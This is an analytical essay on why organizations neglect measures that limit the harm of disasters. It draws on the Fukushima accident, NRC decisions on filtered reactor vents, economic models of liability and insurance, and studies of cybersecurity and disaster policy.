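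The reactors that melted at Fukushima had a compact containment building called the Mark I. *Evaluation of Options*, a 2012 staff analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites a US study in which a Mark I building had about a 75% chance of failing if the core melted. But reactors with Mark I buildings had more ways to get water to the core than other designs, so analysts expected fewer of their cores to melt. Overall, the estimated risk of a large radioactive release was similar to that of other designs.

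In theory, strong prevention made up for weak containment. But a long power failure disables many of the cooling systems at once and makes the vents harder to open.

### Voluntary measures in Japan

In 1992, Japan's government asked nuclear operators to prepare for severe accidents but did not legally require it. Between 1994 and 2002, TEPCO installed vents and connected the emergency generators of neighboring reactors. It then largely stopped adding to these measures, while the United States and European countries went on to prepare for floods and terrorist attacks.

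TEPCO acknowledged the reasons in its 2013 reform plan. The Federation of Electric Power Companies, TEPCO's industry body, had strongly opposed making the measures compulsory. It feared that new requirements would hurt the industry in court, where opponents had sued to revoke the permit of another company's plant. TEPCO believed that if it admitted the measures were needed, it would be "very difficult to explain that current nuclear power stations were sufficiently safe". It also worried about "social unease" and long shutdowns.

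The Japanese parliament's inquiry commission had reached a similar conclusion in July 2012. It found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules through the industry federation because the rules could disrupt its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. It also found that regulators were reluctant to write such rules after committing themselves to the idea that the plants were safe.

This is direct evidence of motive, since TEPCO was explaining why it had neglected preparations for severe accidents, and the explanation embarrassed the company. But TEPCO wrote it two years after the accident, when critics had already dismissed an earlier company report as self-justification and the company needed to show that it had changed. TEPCO also gave other reasons, without ranking them, including cost, extra work and a belief that its plants were safe enough.

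The fear applied to prevention as well as containment. The neglected measures included some that would have helped keep a core from melting, such as an electrical link between Units 1–4 and Units 5 and 6 at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO gave the link low priority because it expected to need it so rarely, and staff had trouble getting money for it.

The fear may still discourage containment more than prevention. A company can present a better pump as a routine improvement, but equipment for use after a core has melted makes sense only if the core can melt. The containment building didn't raise this problem because it was part of the original design. A vent or filter added twenty years later could suggest that the plant had been unsafe all along.

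TEPCO's reviews of foreign accidents show a clearer bias towards prevention. After a flood caused a loss of power at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, TEPCO looked at why the flood defenses had failed and was satisfied that Japanese plants were designed for the worst conceivable tsunamis and high tides. It paid little attention to what would happen if water got in anyway. After the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost all power in 2001, TEPCO told regulators that its good maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, and they accepted this. In both cases TEPCO concentrated on how likely an accident was and neglected the harm it would do.

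TEPCO also lacked reliable methods for estimating the risk from earthquakes and tsunamis. Its safety designers thought they couldn't justify very expensive equipment to the rest of the company without such estimates. This uncertainty made containment measures harder to get approved, even though it also makes them more valuable.

### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators and many of its batteries. Units 1, 2 and 3 lost cooling, and their cores melted over the next few days.

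The plant had vents, but workers struggled to open them without power, and some had to go into dark, highly radioactive areas to turn valves by hand. The delay kept the pressure high, which made it harder to pump in cooling water. Hydrogen escaped from the containment buildings into the larger buildings around them and exploded, which spread more radioactive material and hampered the emergency work.

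At Fukushima Daiichi, workers pumped in water with fire engines and powered instruments and valves with temporary batteries. US regulators had required operators to prepare very similar measures following the terrorist attacks of 2001, but TEPCO hadn't learned of them. The company later thought that having them ready might have slowed the accident and reduced the harm somewhat.

The electrical link might also have helped, because a generator at Unit 6 kept running and supplied Unit 5 as well. But the flood had damaged much of the electrical equipment in Units 1–4, so power from Unit 6 might not have reached the pumps.

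More than 150,000 people left their homes. The evacuation kept radiation doses low, though some frail patients died during or after the move. It couldn't protect the land or people's livelihoods.

TEPCO had neglected prevention too. In 2008, a calculation for the company put the possible height of a tsunami at 15.7 meters, far above the plant's defenses, but TEPCO built no new ones before 2011. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from a separate government inquiry, found problems with both accident prevention and measures to limit the damage outside the plant. Fukushima is therefore stronger evidence that organizations neglect rare disasters than that they favor prevention over containment.

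### What a filter would cost in the United States

The United States had 31 reactors with Mark I containment buildings or the related Mark II. In March 2012 the NRC ordered their operators to install reliable vents, mainly to help keep a core from melting. Its staff then considered both strengthening the vents so that they would work after a core had melted and adding filters.

For each measure, the staff estimated how much it would reduce expected loss (probability times harm) over a reactor's remaining 25 years. They included harm to the public as well as to the operator, so the estimates reflect each measure's value to society.

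The public health benefit of a filter shows how the method works. Without stronger vents or a filter, the expected radiation dose to people within 50 miles was 10.2 person-rem a year for each reactor. A person-rem is a unit for the total dose to a group of people. A filtered vent would reduce this to 2.0, and the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000:

(10.2 − 2.0) × $2,000 = $16,400 a year

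Over 25 years, with future benefits discounted at 3% a year, that comes to about $290,000. Avoided damage to property outside the plant added $600,000, and smaller savings at the plant made up most of the rest.

The table adds up the staff's figures for one reactor. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

| | Stronger vent, no filter | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
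| Benefit if a core melts once in 50,000 reactor-years | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Benefit if a core melts once in 5,000 reactor-years | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |
| Frequency at which the benefit equals the cost | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 4,200 |

The staff's best estimate was one melted core in 50,000 reactor-years. At that frequency, neither measure was worth its cost. If cores melted ten times as often, the stronger vent would clearly be worth its cost, but the filtered one still would not be.

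A filter looks even less worthwhile if the reactor already has the stronger vent. Adding one costs another $14.1 million and brings only about $560,000 in extra benefit at the best-estimate frequency of core melts. The benefit would match the cost if a core melted about once in 2,000 reactor-years.

NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* estimated that filtered vents for all 31 reactors would cost $520 million to $670 million and have benefits worth $42 million to $87 million. Its high estimate of the benefits, $160 million to $230 million, was still below the cost.

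The staff recommended filters anyway. They argued that the estimates were very uncertain, that Mark I and II buildings were likely to fail if a core melted, and that most other countries with such reactors required filters or planned to. They also thought that officials would be less reluctant to order venting if they knew a filter would catch most of the radioactive material. The calculation did not assign a monetary value to any of these benefits.

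The NRC had designed its own procedures mainly for prevention. One of its screening tests measured how much a proposal would reduce the frequency of core melts, so it couldn't score a proposal that helped only after a core had melted. The guidance said this mattered little in practice because there were so few such proposals. The NRC did assess them case by case, and the filters went on to a full analysis.

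### The decisions of 2013 and 2015

In March 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents but not filters. They told the staff to develop a possible rule on filtering, as NRC (2013) explained in a letter to Congress. According to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, was the only commissioner to support the staff's recommendation. The stronger vents had also failed the cost test at the best-estimate frequency, so that test alone doesn't explain the commissioners' decision.

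Power Magazine quoted nuclear consultant Doug True as saying that the major problem at Fukushima had been opening the vents. A filter can't help if nobody can open the vent, so the commissioners' order dealt with the more basic weakness.

Two years later, the staff withdrew their recommendation. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, reported that a more detailed analysis had found a lower chance of a core melting after a long power failure. Operators also planned to pump in water from outside to cool a melted core and help keep it from burning through the containment wall. The water and stronger vents together would provide much of the protection expected from filters. A filter would also do little if radioactive material escaped by another route.

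In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against asking for public comment on filters, according to Senator Edward Markey's office (2015). Markey called filters a "commonsense safety measure". The order for stronger vents stayed in force.

### How much depends on the probability

Refusing to require filters was reasonable by the staff's figures. The case for filters is stronger if cores melt much more often than once in 50,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. At that rate, a filtered vent would be worth its full cost, but adding a filter to a stronger vent still wouldn't be.

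The historical rate is probably too high for US reactors today. Chernobyl's design was very different, the three melted cores at Fukushima had a single cause, and US operators have since added portable pumps and generators. But the staff's estimate could be too low. The 2015 analysis covered power failures caused by earthquakes and by faults inside the plant, but not sabotage, terrorism, or floods like the one that disabled Fukushima.

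Suppose there is a 1% chance that the staff's analysis is badly wrong and that the true rate is one in 500. The overall chance is then

0.99 × 1/50,000 + 0.01 × 1/500 ≈ 1/25,000

This doubles the expected benefit of a filtered vent to about $2.7 million, which is still far below its cost. The chance of such a serious error would have to be about 11% for the vent to be worth $16.1 million.

The harm is also uncertain. In one of the staff's main scenarios, property damage outside the plant came to $850 million, but a much larger release could cause $33 billion. If every melted core caused a release that large, preventing the damage would be worth $11.6 million per reactor even at the staff's best-estimate frequency. In 2016, Japan's government put the total cost of Fukushima, including dismantling the plant, at ¥21.5 trillion (then about $190 billion), only part of which a filter would have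 avoided.

The NRC's refusal to require plans for managing a melted core is harder to justify on cost, because operators already had such plans. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015), because the plans were voluntary, the NRC couldn't review them or penalize operators for inadequate ones. Japan had also relied on voluntary preparation before Fukushima, though US operators had to meet other emergency requirements.

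### Requirements in 2026

Vent filters were already compulsory in much of Europe by 2013 (Daly, 2013, *US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents*). The US still doesn't require them. Japan's new regulator made severe-accident measures compulsory in 2013, and operators of boiling-water reactors like those at Fukushima had to install filtered vents before restarting the reactors.

Japanese plants must also have a separate backup facility from which staff can cool the reactor and control the pressure in its containment building after a terrorist attack. In 2020 the operator of the Sendai plant had to shut down two reactors because it had missed the deadline for building the backup facility.

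In August 2026 the regulator said it would relax that deadline, giving operators five years from the start of a reactor's operation instead of from the approval of their construction plans, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The Onagawa 2 reactor would then not have to shut down in December, but its operator would still have to build the facility.

Containment also matters when operators can't be trusted to estimate the danger correctly. In September 2026, Chubu Electric said it would withdraw its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). An independent committee had found that staff felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data submitted to the regulator. Unit 4, one of the two reactors, had received a filtered vent system by August 2015, according to Enformable's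 *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015). The filter could limit the harm from an earthquake stronger than the data indicated, but only if it survived the shaking.

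## Economic explanations: who pays for the harm

Where no regulator requires containment, economists explain an organization's choice mainly by who bears the cost when something goes wrong. Some of their models predict that an organization will neglect containment in particular, but others predict it will neglect prevention.

Many of the models build on a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who called prevention self-protection and containment self-insurance.

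### A limit on what the firm pays

A firm that pays a fixed share of whatever harm it causes has no special reason to favor prevention over containment. A liability limit can give it one, because the firm then pays for all the harm up to the limit and none beyond it. The limit may be a legal cap or the total value of the firm's assets.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay for all the harm they cause "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so takes too little care. In his model the size of the harm is fixed, so care can only make an accident less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, let the firm reduce the harm as well, and found that limited assets affect prevention and harm reduction very differently.

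Write A for the limit. As before, x is spending on prevention, y is spending on containment, p is the probability of an accident and L is the harm. The firm's total yearly cost is

x + y + p(x) × min(L(y), A)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. As long as the harm is greater than A, the firm pays A after any accident. Spending more on containment then adds to y and saves nothing, so the cheapest choice is to spend zero. Prevention still pays, because it reduces how often the firm has to pay A. The firm spends on it until the last dollar removes one dollar of expected payments, or −p′(x) × A = 1.

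Suppose the limit is $50 million, the harm would be $500 million and the probability is 2% a year. The expected loss to society is $10 million a year, of which the firm expects to pay $1 million. The table compares the savings from three measures that each cost $0.4 million a year, before subtracting that cost.

| Measure | Saves the firm | Saves society |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability to 1% | $0.5 million | $5 million |
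| Cut the harm to $100 million | Nothing | $8 million |
| Cut the harm to $20 million | $0.6 million | $9.6 million |

The firm would buy the prevention and refuse to cut the harm to $100 million, although society would gain more from the cut. If the same money could bring the harm down to $20 million, containment would become the firm's best purchase. Only the part of the reduction below the limit saves it anything:

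2% × ($50 million − $20 million) = $0.6 million

According to Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, a firm buys a containment measure like these if the limit is at least the remaining harm plus the measure's cost divided by the probability. The cut to $20 million requires a limit of at least $20 million + $0.4 million ÷ 0.02 = $40 million, so a limit of $50 million is high enough. The cut to $100 million would require at least $120 million.

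The form of the limit matters more than the amount the firm expects to pay. A firm with no limit that escaped nine out of ten lawsuits would also expect to pay $1 million a year. But cutting the harm to $100 million would save that firm $0.8 million, so it would buy the measure.

### Too much prevention

A firm that gives up on containment may even spend too much on prevention. Suppose cutting the harm to $20 million costs $0.8 million a year instead of $0.4 million, while halving the probability still costs $0.4 million. The totals below include the cost of the measures and the expected loss.

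| Measures bought | Firm's yearly cost | Society's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Prevention only | $0.9 million | $5.4 million |
| Containment only | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Both | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

Containment alone is best for society, because halving the probability of a $20 million accident saves only $0.2 million, but the firm does best by buying only prevention.

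Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, call this a substitution effect. They add that prevention can also be excessive when the firm pays for safety out of the same assets that would compensate victims. The firm would lose that money in an accident anyway, so the victims in effect bear part of the cost. In their models, either effect can push spending on making accidents less likely above the best level for society, but neither can do so for spending that only reduces the harm.

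They illustrate the difference with a firm that has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 120. If the firm spends less on containment and the harm doubles to 240, society's expected loss rises by 12 but the firm's expected payment stays at 10. If it spends less on prevention and the probability doubles instead, society's expected loss also rises by 12, but the firm's expected payment rises by 10.

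A very low limit discourages both prevention and containment. At the prices in the last table, a firm would buy neither if its limit were below $40 million, only prevention if it were between $40 million and $80 million, and only containment if it were above $80 million. A small increase in a legal cap could therefore add prevention without adding containment.

Courts can also change the firm's choice. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays no damages if it took the measures that the court considers reasonable. If the court expects containment, a firm that has it pays only the $0.8 million a year, and a limit of $40 million is enough to make that its cheapest choice. Doubling the damages would instead move a firm with a limit of $100 million from containment to prevention alone, because containment would then cost it $1.6 million a year and prevention alone $1.4 million. The 2003 article therefore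 recommends negligence with damages equal to the actual harm, which works only if courts know what reasonable containment is.

The liability model fits best where the harm falls on outsiders and far exceeds the liability limit, as with oil spills under the 1990 damages cap. It applies much less well to harm the organization suffers itself, such as Jaguar Land Rover's lost production, because the organization saves money for each day of stoppage it avoids.

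### Insurance and expected rescues

Insurance and containment both leave a company with more money after a loss, so one can replace the other. Ehrlich and Becker found that when insurance gets cheaper, people buy more of it and spend less on reducing their losses.

If an insurer charged only the expected loss, the company with a 10% chance of losing $10 million would pay 10 cents for each dollar of cover, or $1 million a year to insure the full amount. If containment halves the loss, the company needs half as much cover and saves $500,000 a year. An uninsured company that feared bankruptcy would pay more than $500,000 for that containment, but insurance removes its reason to pay extra.

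Prevention lowers the fair price of cover. Halving the probability of a loss brings that price down to 5 cents per dollar, but the company saves money only if the insurer notices. An insurer that charges everyone 10 cents per dollar discourages prevention but still rewards containment, which reduces the amount of cover a company needs. If the insurer instead charges a flat premium to cover any loss, it rewards neither. If the premium follows the company's risk, either measure saves the company $500,000.

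Pricing insurance by risk can still shift spending away from containment. Courbage and colleagues report that Chang and Ehrlich showed in 1985 that, under common assumptions about risk aversion, people replace containment with insurance when prevention is rewarded with cheaper insurance. Insurance also becomes more attractive relative to containment when losses are rare. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang explain in *Secure or Insure?* (2008) that Ehrlich and Becker assumed containment costs the same however rare the loss is, while the price of insurance falls with the probability of loss. If the annual chance of a loss is one in a thousand, the fair price of $10 million of cover is $10,000 a year. Insurance may then be the sensible choice for the company, but the payout doesn't undo harm to anyone else.

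A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear. A government can make the insurance compulsory. In the $500 million example, full cover at a fair price would cost the firm $10 million a year. Cutting the harm to $100 million would reduce the premium by $8 million, so the firm would gladly spend $0.4 million to do it.

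This remedy depends on what the insurer can check. Shavell found that if an insurer can't observe how careful its customers are, compulsory full insurance leads them to take no care, because even their own assets are no longer at risk. He contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can verify cheaply, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which it may not be able to judge. Containment measures also differ in how easily an insurer can check them. It is easier to confirm that a company owns a capping stack than that it could rebuild 500 servers in a week.

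An expected government rescue is like insurance without a premium, so the firm gets no discount for reducing the risk. If the government would cover everything beyond what the owners can lose, the owners face the same calculation as under a liability limit. A bank's shareholders still want to avoid a failure that would wipe them out, but they gain little from making that failure cheaper for taxpayers.

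Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2004) similarly conclude in *Country Insurance* that insuring a government against a financial crisis could discourage reforms that soften a crisis and would probably encourage reforms that pay off more when no crisis comes. The second kind of reform isn't necessarily prevention, so the result supports the idea that rescues weaken containment but not the idea that they shift money to prevention.

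### Fear of a large loss

Greater risk aversion raises spending on containment more reliably than spending on prevention. Dionne and Eeckhoudt proved this for a simple model in 1985. It happens because a company that pays for prevention may still suffer the full loss, which makes the worst outcome slightly worse.

Suppose the company facing the $10 million loss owns $12 million. If the loss occurs, it has $2 million left. If it had spent $0.3 million on prevention and the loss still occurred, it would have $1.7 million left. If it had instead spent the $0.3 million on containment that halves the loss, it would have $6.7 million left.

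If the owners value every doubling of their wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion, they would pay up to about $1.3 million a year to halve the harm and about $0.8 million to halve the probability. Someone who cared only about average losses would pay up to $0.5 million for either.

In this example, fear of a large loss makes both measures more valuable, as it usually does when losses are rare. In one standard case that Courbage and colleagues describe, more risk-averse people spend more on prevention if the probability of loss is below one half, and less if it is above. One explanation is that outcomes are most uncertain at a probability of one half, so cutting the probability from 10% to 5% makes the outcome more predictable, while cutting it from 90% to 80% makes it less predictable.

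Risk aversion should therefore raise spending on both prevention and containment, and often more on containment, for the rare disasters where people most often complain that containment is missing. If organizations still neglect containment, something else must outweigh this effect. Good insurance could, because it removes the fear of ruin. Dispersed ownership could too, because shareholders who own small parts of many companies can accept a large loss at one.

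### Shared protection and private backups

Companies may also neglect prevention because others get part of the benefit. *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* (Muermann and Kunreuther, 2007) considers neighbors in an apartment building, where a fire in one home can spread to another. Suppose each of two homes has a 10% chance a year of starting a fire, and any fire spreads and does $100,000 of damage in each home. Each owner then has a 19% chance a year of a loss. If one owner halves the chance of a fire starting in their home, the chance of a loss falls to 14.5% for both owners.

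If premiums follow the risk, each of the two owners saves $4,500. If the measure costs $6,000 a year, the owner who would have to pay for it refuses, although together they would gain $3,000. Muermann and Kunreuther find that owners who can't coordinate spend too little on prevention even when insurers price the risk correctly. A deductible, the first part of a loss that the policyholder pays, can partly correct this by giving each owner more reason to avoid a fire.

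Grossklags and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computer networks. In their model, each firm can spend on protection, which helps secure the whole network, or on backups, which help only the firm that makes them. The result depends on how the firms' efforts combine.

In one version, each firm's security depends on the average effort of all firms. Suppose ten firms each expect to lose $100,000 a year. Full protection costs a firm $20,000, and backups that would remove its whole loss cost $50,000. Buying protection alone saves a firm only $10,000, because the other nine get the rest of the benefit. So every firm buys backups, and together they spend $500,000. If they all agreed to buy protection instead, they would spend $200,000 and be just as safe.

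In another version, the attacker can reach everyone through the worst-protected firm. All ten firms might then buy protection, but only if they trust one another. At the same prices, protection is worth buying only if the weakest firm has at least 62.5% of full protection. Below that, everyone does better with backups. In a large network, even a small chance that one firm will drop out can make the others switch to backups.

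In these two versions, firms choose containment where prevention would cost the group less, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. But firms can also favor prevention in this model. If the attacker harms only the least protected firm, each firm tries to be slightly better protected than the next. With the prices above, a firm relies on backups half the time when there are two firms, but only about 7% of the time when there are ten. Firms then usually spend more on protection than is best for the group, because some of that money only diverts the attacker to another firm.

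Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002) argue in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* that governments subsidize terrorism insurance partly to discourage potential targets from protecting themselves, because terrorists can respond to well-guarded targets by choosing more vulnerable ones.

The network model assumes that firms are identical and indifferent to risk, and that backups can eliminate a firm's entire loss. In practice, backups don't help with stolen data. Some containment also protects others, such as an internal boundary that keeps an intruder in one hospital from reaching the next. The prediction that firms will favor containment therefore applies better to backups than to network segmentation.

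### When separate agencies ignore each other's savings

Containment can displace prevention within a single organization too. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, describe an island where one branch of government builds dikes against floods and another stores food for flood years. The island floods every second year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with 15-foot dikes.

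Suppose each flood destroys 1,000 tons of food, and the food agency stores enough in dry years for people to eat equally well every year. The average loss is 500 tons a year without dikes, 167 with the lower dikes and 91 with the higher ones. The lower dikes save 333 tons a year because people need to store much less.

If the dike agency ignores this saving, it sees only that people eat as well in flood years as in dry ones. Preventing floods then seems to have no benefit, so the agency builds no dikes. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to give too much attention to insurance-type measures and too little to making disasters less likely. They argue that the problem remains even if each extra ton is harder to store than the last.

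The remedy is to count the saved food as a benefit of the dikes. A central office could calculate both budgets, or one agency could decide first, knowing how the other would respond. A company could do the same by crediting its prevention staff with any savings on recovery equipment.

This theory depends on containment working very well. If floods still do serious damage despite containment, the dike agency has a reason to prevent them. Also, if ministers judge the agency by how many floods occur, it will build dikes even when storing food would be cheaper.

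### Evidence that could separate the models

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for in spending records.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Liability limit | When a limit rises far enough, containment jumps and prevention may fall |
| Insurance or expected rescue | Containment falls when a rescue becomes more likely, and rises when insurers start to reward it |
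| Fear of a large loss | Owners with most of their wealth in one firm spend more on containment than investors who own shares in many |
| Shared protection | As more firms join a network, each spends less on prevention and relies more on backups |
| Attacks on the weakest target | As the number of targets grows, firms rely less on backups and more on protection |
| Separate agencies | Prevention rises when one office controls both budgets |

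Two of the explanations predict opposite effects of wealth on containment spending. Under a liability limit, richer firms should spend more on containment because they have more to lose in court. But Courbage and colleagues report that people who become less risk averse as they get richer spend less on reducing a loss of a given size.

In the British survey, large businesses were about three times as likely as businesses in general to have an incident response plan, which fits the liability explanation better. However, large businesses have more systems to lose, and writing a plan costs them less per employee. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same firms before and after a change in what they can be made to pay. The US limit on oil spill damages is of little use for this, because it rose mainly with inflation and regulators began requiring well-capping equipment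 in the meantime.

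## Organizational explanations and how the cases compare

Some explanations for neglected containment concern how people judge risks and how organizations divide work and credit. They don't depend on who pays for the harm. Most of them explain neglect of safety in general better than they explain a preference for prevention over containment.

### The appeal of zero risk

People often value eliminating a risk more than reducing it. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 students to imagine that they couldn't decide whether to insure some property, then offered them "probabilistic insurance" at half the premium. After a loss, there was a 50% chance that the insurer would collect the other half of the premium and pay in full, and a 50% chance that it would refund the payment and leave the customer with the loss. Eighty percent of the students declined. Under the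 standard theory of risk aversion, anyone undecided about ordinary insurance should have accepted.

Most prevention leaves some of the risk in place, just as containment usually leaves some of the harm, so this does not by itself explain why organizations neglect containment in particular. Kahneman and Tversky compared probabilistic insurance to a burglar alarm, which makes a burglary less likely without ruling it out.

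Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for the same preference among people with an interest in policy. They mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and waste-policy experts, and 433 replied. Response rates ranged from 9% for legislators to 45% for judges.

One question described leaking landfills that would cause eight cases of cancer a year in a large city and four in a smaller one. Respondents ranked three ways of spending a limited clean-up budget. One plan halved the cases in both cities, one concentrated on the large city, and one cleaned up the smaller city's landfill completely. Half the respondents saw a version in which every plan prevented six cases, while the rest saw one in which the complete clean-up prevented only five.

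When the complete clean-up prevented fewer cases than the other plans, 42% of respondents still did not rank it last. Baron and colleagues call this a zero-risk bias, but the figure probably overstates it, since random ranking would produce the same result two times out of three. Only 11% ranked it first. When all the plans were equally good, 18% ranked it first, fewer than the third expected by chance. A minority of respondents were evidently willing to accept more cancer to reach zero at one site.

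This preference favors whichever measure seems able to reduce a risk or loss to zero. Suppose a company has a 10% annual chance of losing $10 million, and one known cause accounts for two of those percentage points. Eliminating that cause saves $200,000 a year on average, while containment that halves the harm saves $500,000. A manager with this preference might still eliminate the cause. But the same manager might also like a backup system that is supposed to restore every file, so the preference doesn't always work against containment.

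The survey also suggests that people judge companies by their conduct more than by the harm they do. Baron and colleagues asked what share of the cost of cleaning up contaminated groundwater a company should pay. The average answer was 98% if the company had broken government standards, 63% if it had followed them, and 47% if it had also used the best available technology. A manager who expects to be judged this way gains a lot from being able to show that the company followed the rules. The effect on containment depends on whether the rules require it, as they do for reactor buildings.

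### Credit for harm that didn't happen

Managers may neglect safety because its successes are hard to see. Repenning and Sterman (2001) made this complaint in the title of a management article, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They asked why most companies that adopt improvement methods such as lean production get no significant results from them. They studied improvement in general, so the article isn't evidence about prevention and containment in particular.

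If anything, the benefits of prevention should be harder to see than those of containment. Nobody sees the fire that a smoking ban prevented, but when a fire stops at a fire door, people can see what the door did because the kitchen is burned and the hall is undamaged.

Containment is at a disadvantage if an organization counts failures instead of losses. Suppose two managers each start with ten failures a year, costing $1 million apiece. One prevents half of the failures, leaving losses of $5 million. The other cuts the cost of each failure to $200,000, leaving losses of $2 million. The manager who invested in containment saved more money but has twice as many failures to explain. So invisible success can lead an organization to prefer prevention, but only if it uses a performance measure like this.

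### Benefits that arrive late

Spending on safety reduces profits now and pays off later, if at all. Jalali (2017), in *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, tested whether experience helps managers allow for this delay. Participants played a computer game in which they ran a company for five simulated years and tried to earn as much profit as possible. Thirty-eight were professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in IT and security, and 29 were master's students with none.

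Each year in the game, players could put up to 5% of the IT budget into each of prevention, detection and response. Response included the ability to recover, so it was partly containment. Five cyberattacks struck in each run, at fixed times in one version and at random times in the other. Players who invested early earned less at first but did much better once the attacks began.

Across 1,479 runs, Jalali found no statistically significant difference between the professionals' best results and the students'. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) reports a similar result from a larger tabletop security game, in which 948 players took part in 208 sessions and no group of experts made significantly better decisions than the others.

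Jalali also concluded that the professionals learned to invest earlier by playing repeatedly, but the evidence is weak. Professionals who played more runs had higher best scores, with a correlation of 0.35 in the version with fixed attacks. However, a player's best score tends to rise with the number of attempts even if the player learns nothing. The students' correlation was slightly higher, at 0.39, but wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because there were fewer students.

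In the game, all three kinds of capability took time to build, so the delay explains why managers might neglect both prevention and containment. Jalali didn't study which of them players favored. The article remarks that many organizations seem to consider prevention and detection while ignoring response, but this is based on work with managers, and the article gives no figures to support it.

### Separate teams for prevention and response

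The most direct evidence of a preference for prevention comes from two focus groups in South Korea. For *Information security strategies*, Ahmad, Maynard and Park questioned 11 security and IT specialists from eight organizations, mostly in software or IT services. All 11 said their organizations put prevention first. One security manager said detection and reaction got "less attention". Most of the organizations kept their public-facing servers in a separate zone but showed little other sign of network segmentation. Nobody mentioned incident response or disaster recovery as an influence on security strategy.

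Ahmad and colleagues partly blame the position of the security managers, who were in middle management or lower, usually had technical backgrounds, and worked for senior managers who saw their job as keeping systems available. That could explain a focus on blocking attacks, though a company that cares about availability also has good reason to invest in recovery.

Eight organizations are too few to represent even South Korean companies. Ahmad and colleagues' categories may also exaggerate the preference for prevention. When one company closed off infected parts of its network to stop a virus from spreading, the researchers treated this as supporting prevention, although it limits the harm after an infection.

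In *Incident-Centered Information Security*, Baskerville, Spagnoletti and Kim (2014) compared how three European organizations balanced prevention with response. They associate prevention with threats that an organization can predict and response with those it can't. They say that prevention "may dominate" in commercial organizations, but three organizations are too few to show how common this pattern is.

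Large organizations often assign prevention and damage containment to different teams. Ahmad, Desouza and colleagues argue from earlier case studies that these teams share too little information, in *How integration of cyber security management and incident response enables organizational learning*. The paper gives the example of an imaginary carmaker whose research server crashes. The response team restores it within a day and notices that somebody has deleted the server's logs, but writes no formal report because the incident seems minor. The security managers never learn of a possible theft, and two years later a competitor releases a very similar car.

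In that story, the missing report harms prevention because the security managers don't know there is a weakness to fix. But the same separation could harm containment more. Dividing a network or setting up backups has to happen before an attack, and is usually the job of the people who design and protect the systems. The response team is more likely to know what would have made recovery easier. If its advice never reaches the designers, they may underestimate the value of containment. Researchers could test this by comparing companies before and after they merge the two teams.

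### Voters reward relief

The strongest evidence against the usual claim comes from American disaster policy, where the government favors relief over both prevention and containment. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes for 3,141 US counties and similar areas, excluding Alaska, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national changes in each election year.

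Voters rewarded the president's party for relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points. At that rate, one extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet preparedness appeared to be a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so each extra dollar saved

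(0.00105 × $47 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

They then added the savings in later cycles, assuming 4% interest and that the protection loses 6% of its value each year. This brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar in the first cycle. The method may also overstate the return. Healy and Malhotra added one dollar per person to each county's spending before taking logarithms, so where spending was low, a 1% increase raised their measure by less than 1%. They did not adjust for this difference when they calculated the return.

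The $15 is also an average over existing projects. Healy and Malhotra note that the best unfunded project would probably return somewhat less. But the return could fall well below $15 and preparedness would still be worthwhile for society.

Nobody can prevent a hurricane, so if the hurricane counts as the failure, most of this preparedness is containment. In that case, the study supports the claim that the government underinvests in containment, but the money went to relief instead of prevention. If the failure is a flooded town, a levee counts as prevention, and the government neglected prevention too. Wildfire budgets have a similar imbalance.

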